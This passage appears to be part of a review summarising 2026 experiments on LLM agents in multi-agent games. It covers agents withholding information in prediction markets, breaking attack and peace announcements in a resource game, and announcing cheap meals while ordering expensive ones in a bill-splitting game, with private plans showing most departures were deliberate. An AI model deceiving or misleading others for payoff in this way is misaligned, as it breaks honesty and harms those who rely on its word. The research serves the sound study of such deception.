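Agents in the experiments above had a secret to protect, but an agent in a market may hide what it knows because the information is worth money. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three AI agents bet on whether a company's profit would exceed a certain level. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts about the company's sales, and each agent knew one or two of them. The agents took turns trading and were told to maximise their payoff. Each agent wrote notes that only it could read later. In about half of the markets, the agents could also post comments that all three could read.

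Nobody told the agents to lie, but one that still had trades to make could profit by withholding its information. If all three had shared what they knew, they could have worked out the correct answer. In the hardest version, all three facts were true, and the company reached the profit level only if exactly two were. Each agent knew that two of the facts were true, but not whether the third was. The other two agents could have worked out the answer from a single honest comment. Yet in the first set of experiments, the median market for this version gave the correct answer a 50% chance. Across all versions, allowing public comments made no significant difference to accuracy.

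In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes. This does not prove deception, because the notes also contained reasoning, and a comment of a few words can reveal everything an agent knows. Galanis therefore had another language model judge how much each comment revealed about the agent's private information. Agents revealed less in the opening rounds and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Some markets could end in any of these three rounds, but the same pattern appeared in markets that everyone knew would last nine rounds. Galanis takes this as a sign that the agents were imitating end-of-game behaviour without planning ahead. Another possible explanation is that the third agent always traded in these rounds, after the other two had acted.

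In a later set of markets, Galanis told the same models which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier ones. Their comments became more deceptive, and shorter relative to their notes. The models were given information about past experiments, so this result does not show what happens when an agent's own messages become public. The cause is also less certain because Galanis ran these markets after the others instead of assigning the information at random during the same period.

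Galanis varied whether the agents had a public channel, but agents without one could not message each other at all. The comparison therefore shows how public comments affected prices, not whether agents are more honest in public than in private.

### Public announcements and later actions

When an agent announces what it will do next, others can compare its words with its actions. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game with 20 agents that all ran the small model GPT-5 mini. The agents competed for resources and could attack their neighbours, but everybody lost if they exhausted a shared resource. In most versions, each agent could tell its neighbours whether it planned to attack on the next turn, and whom.

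Agents departed from 44% of their announcements when they had no permission to lie, and from 65% when the prompt said they were allowed to. Bhandary and colleagues count all these departures as lies, but some may have been changes of mind. For example, an agent might announce an attack and then find a better target.

The agents usually announced an attack and then either did not attack or attacked somebody else. They promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2% of cases. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, broken promises of peace became rarer, but the overall rate of false announcements barely changed. A record of past behaviour may therefore discourage the most harmful lies without making agents honest in general.

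The researchers also tested disclosure, which meant telling the agents how much of the shared resource remained. This did not make the agents' announcements any more public. Between 65% and 70% of announcements were false with or without this information. When agents had it, they made more empty threats but less often named one target and attacked another.

Announcements affected the game even though many were false. With announcements, 7% of games ended with the resource exhausted, compared with 40% without them. But far fewer agents survived, because the number of attacks did not fall and the attacks eliminated more agents. The game rewarded survival and successful competition, and lying could help with either.

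In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated lies from changes of mind by asking each agent for a private plan before its public announcement. The five agents then heard one another's announcements and privately chose their actions. After each of ten rounds, every agent saw what the others had done. The researchers told the agents to maximise their outcomes but did not tell them to lie. However, asking separately for a plan and an announcement may have suggested that the two could differ.

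How often agents departed from their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 departed from 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most departures, more than 90% of them were already in the agent's private plan, so most were not changes of mind.

In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but everyone would be better off if they all ordered cheap ones. In groups that mixed one Claude agent with GPT agents, nearly all the agents began by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one. Seeing one another's choices led them to announce their orders truthfully by the fourth round, but they still ordered the expensive meal and earned no more than before.

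Exposure did not always have even this effect. In groups made up entirely of GPT agents, 90% to 100% of announcements in the same game were false in every round. This was close to a babbling equilibrium, since all five agents ordered expensive meals and reported almost no trust in one another, and so had nothing to lose by making false announcements.

A more trusting agent could do far worse. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the others earned 2.62, because it tended to order a cheap meal when they announced that they would. When it could hear all the other announcements before making its own, its average fell to −0.10. Every version of the experiment used public announcements, so the results cannot show whether private ones would have been more or less honest.
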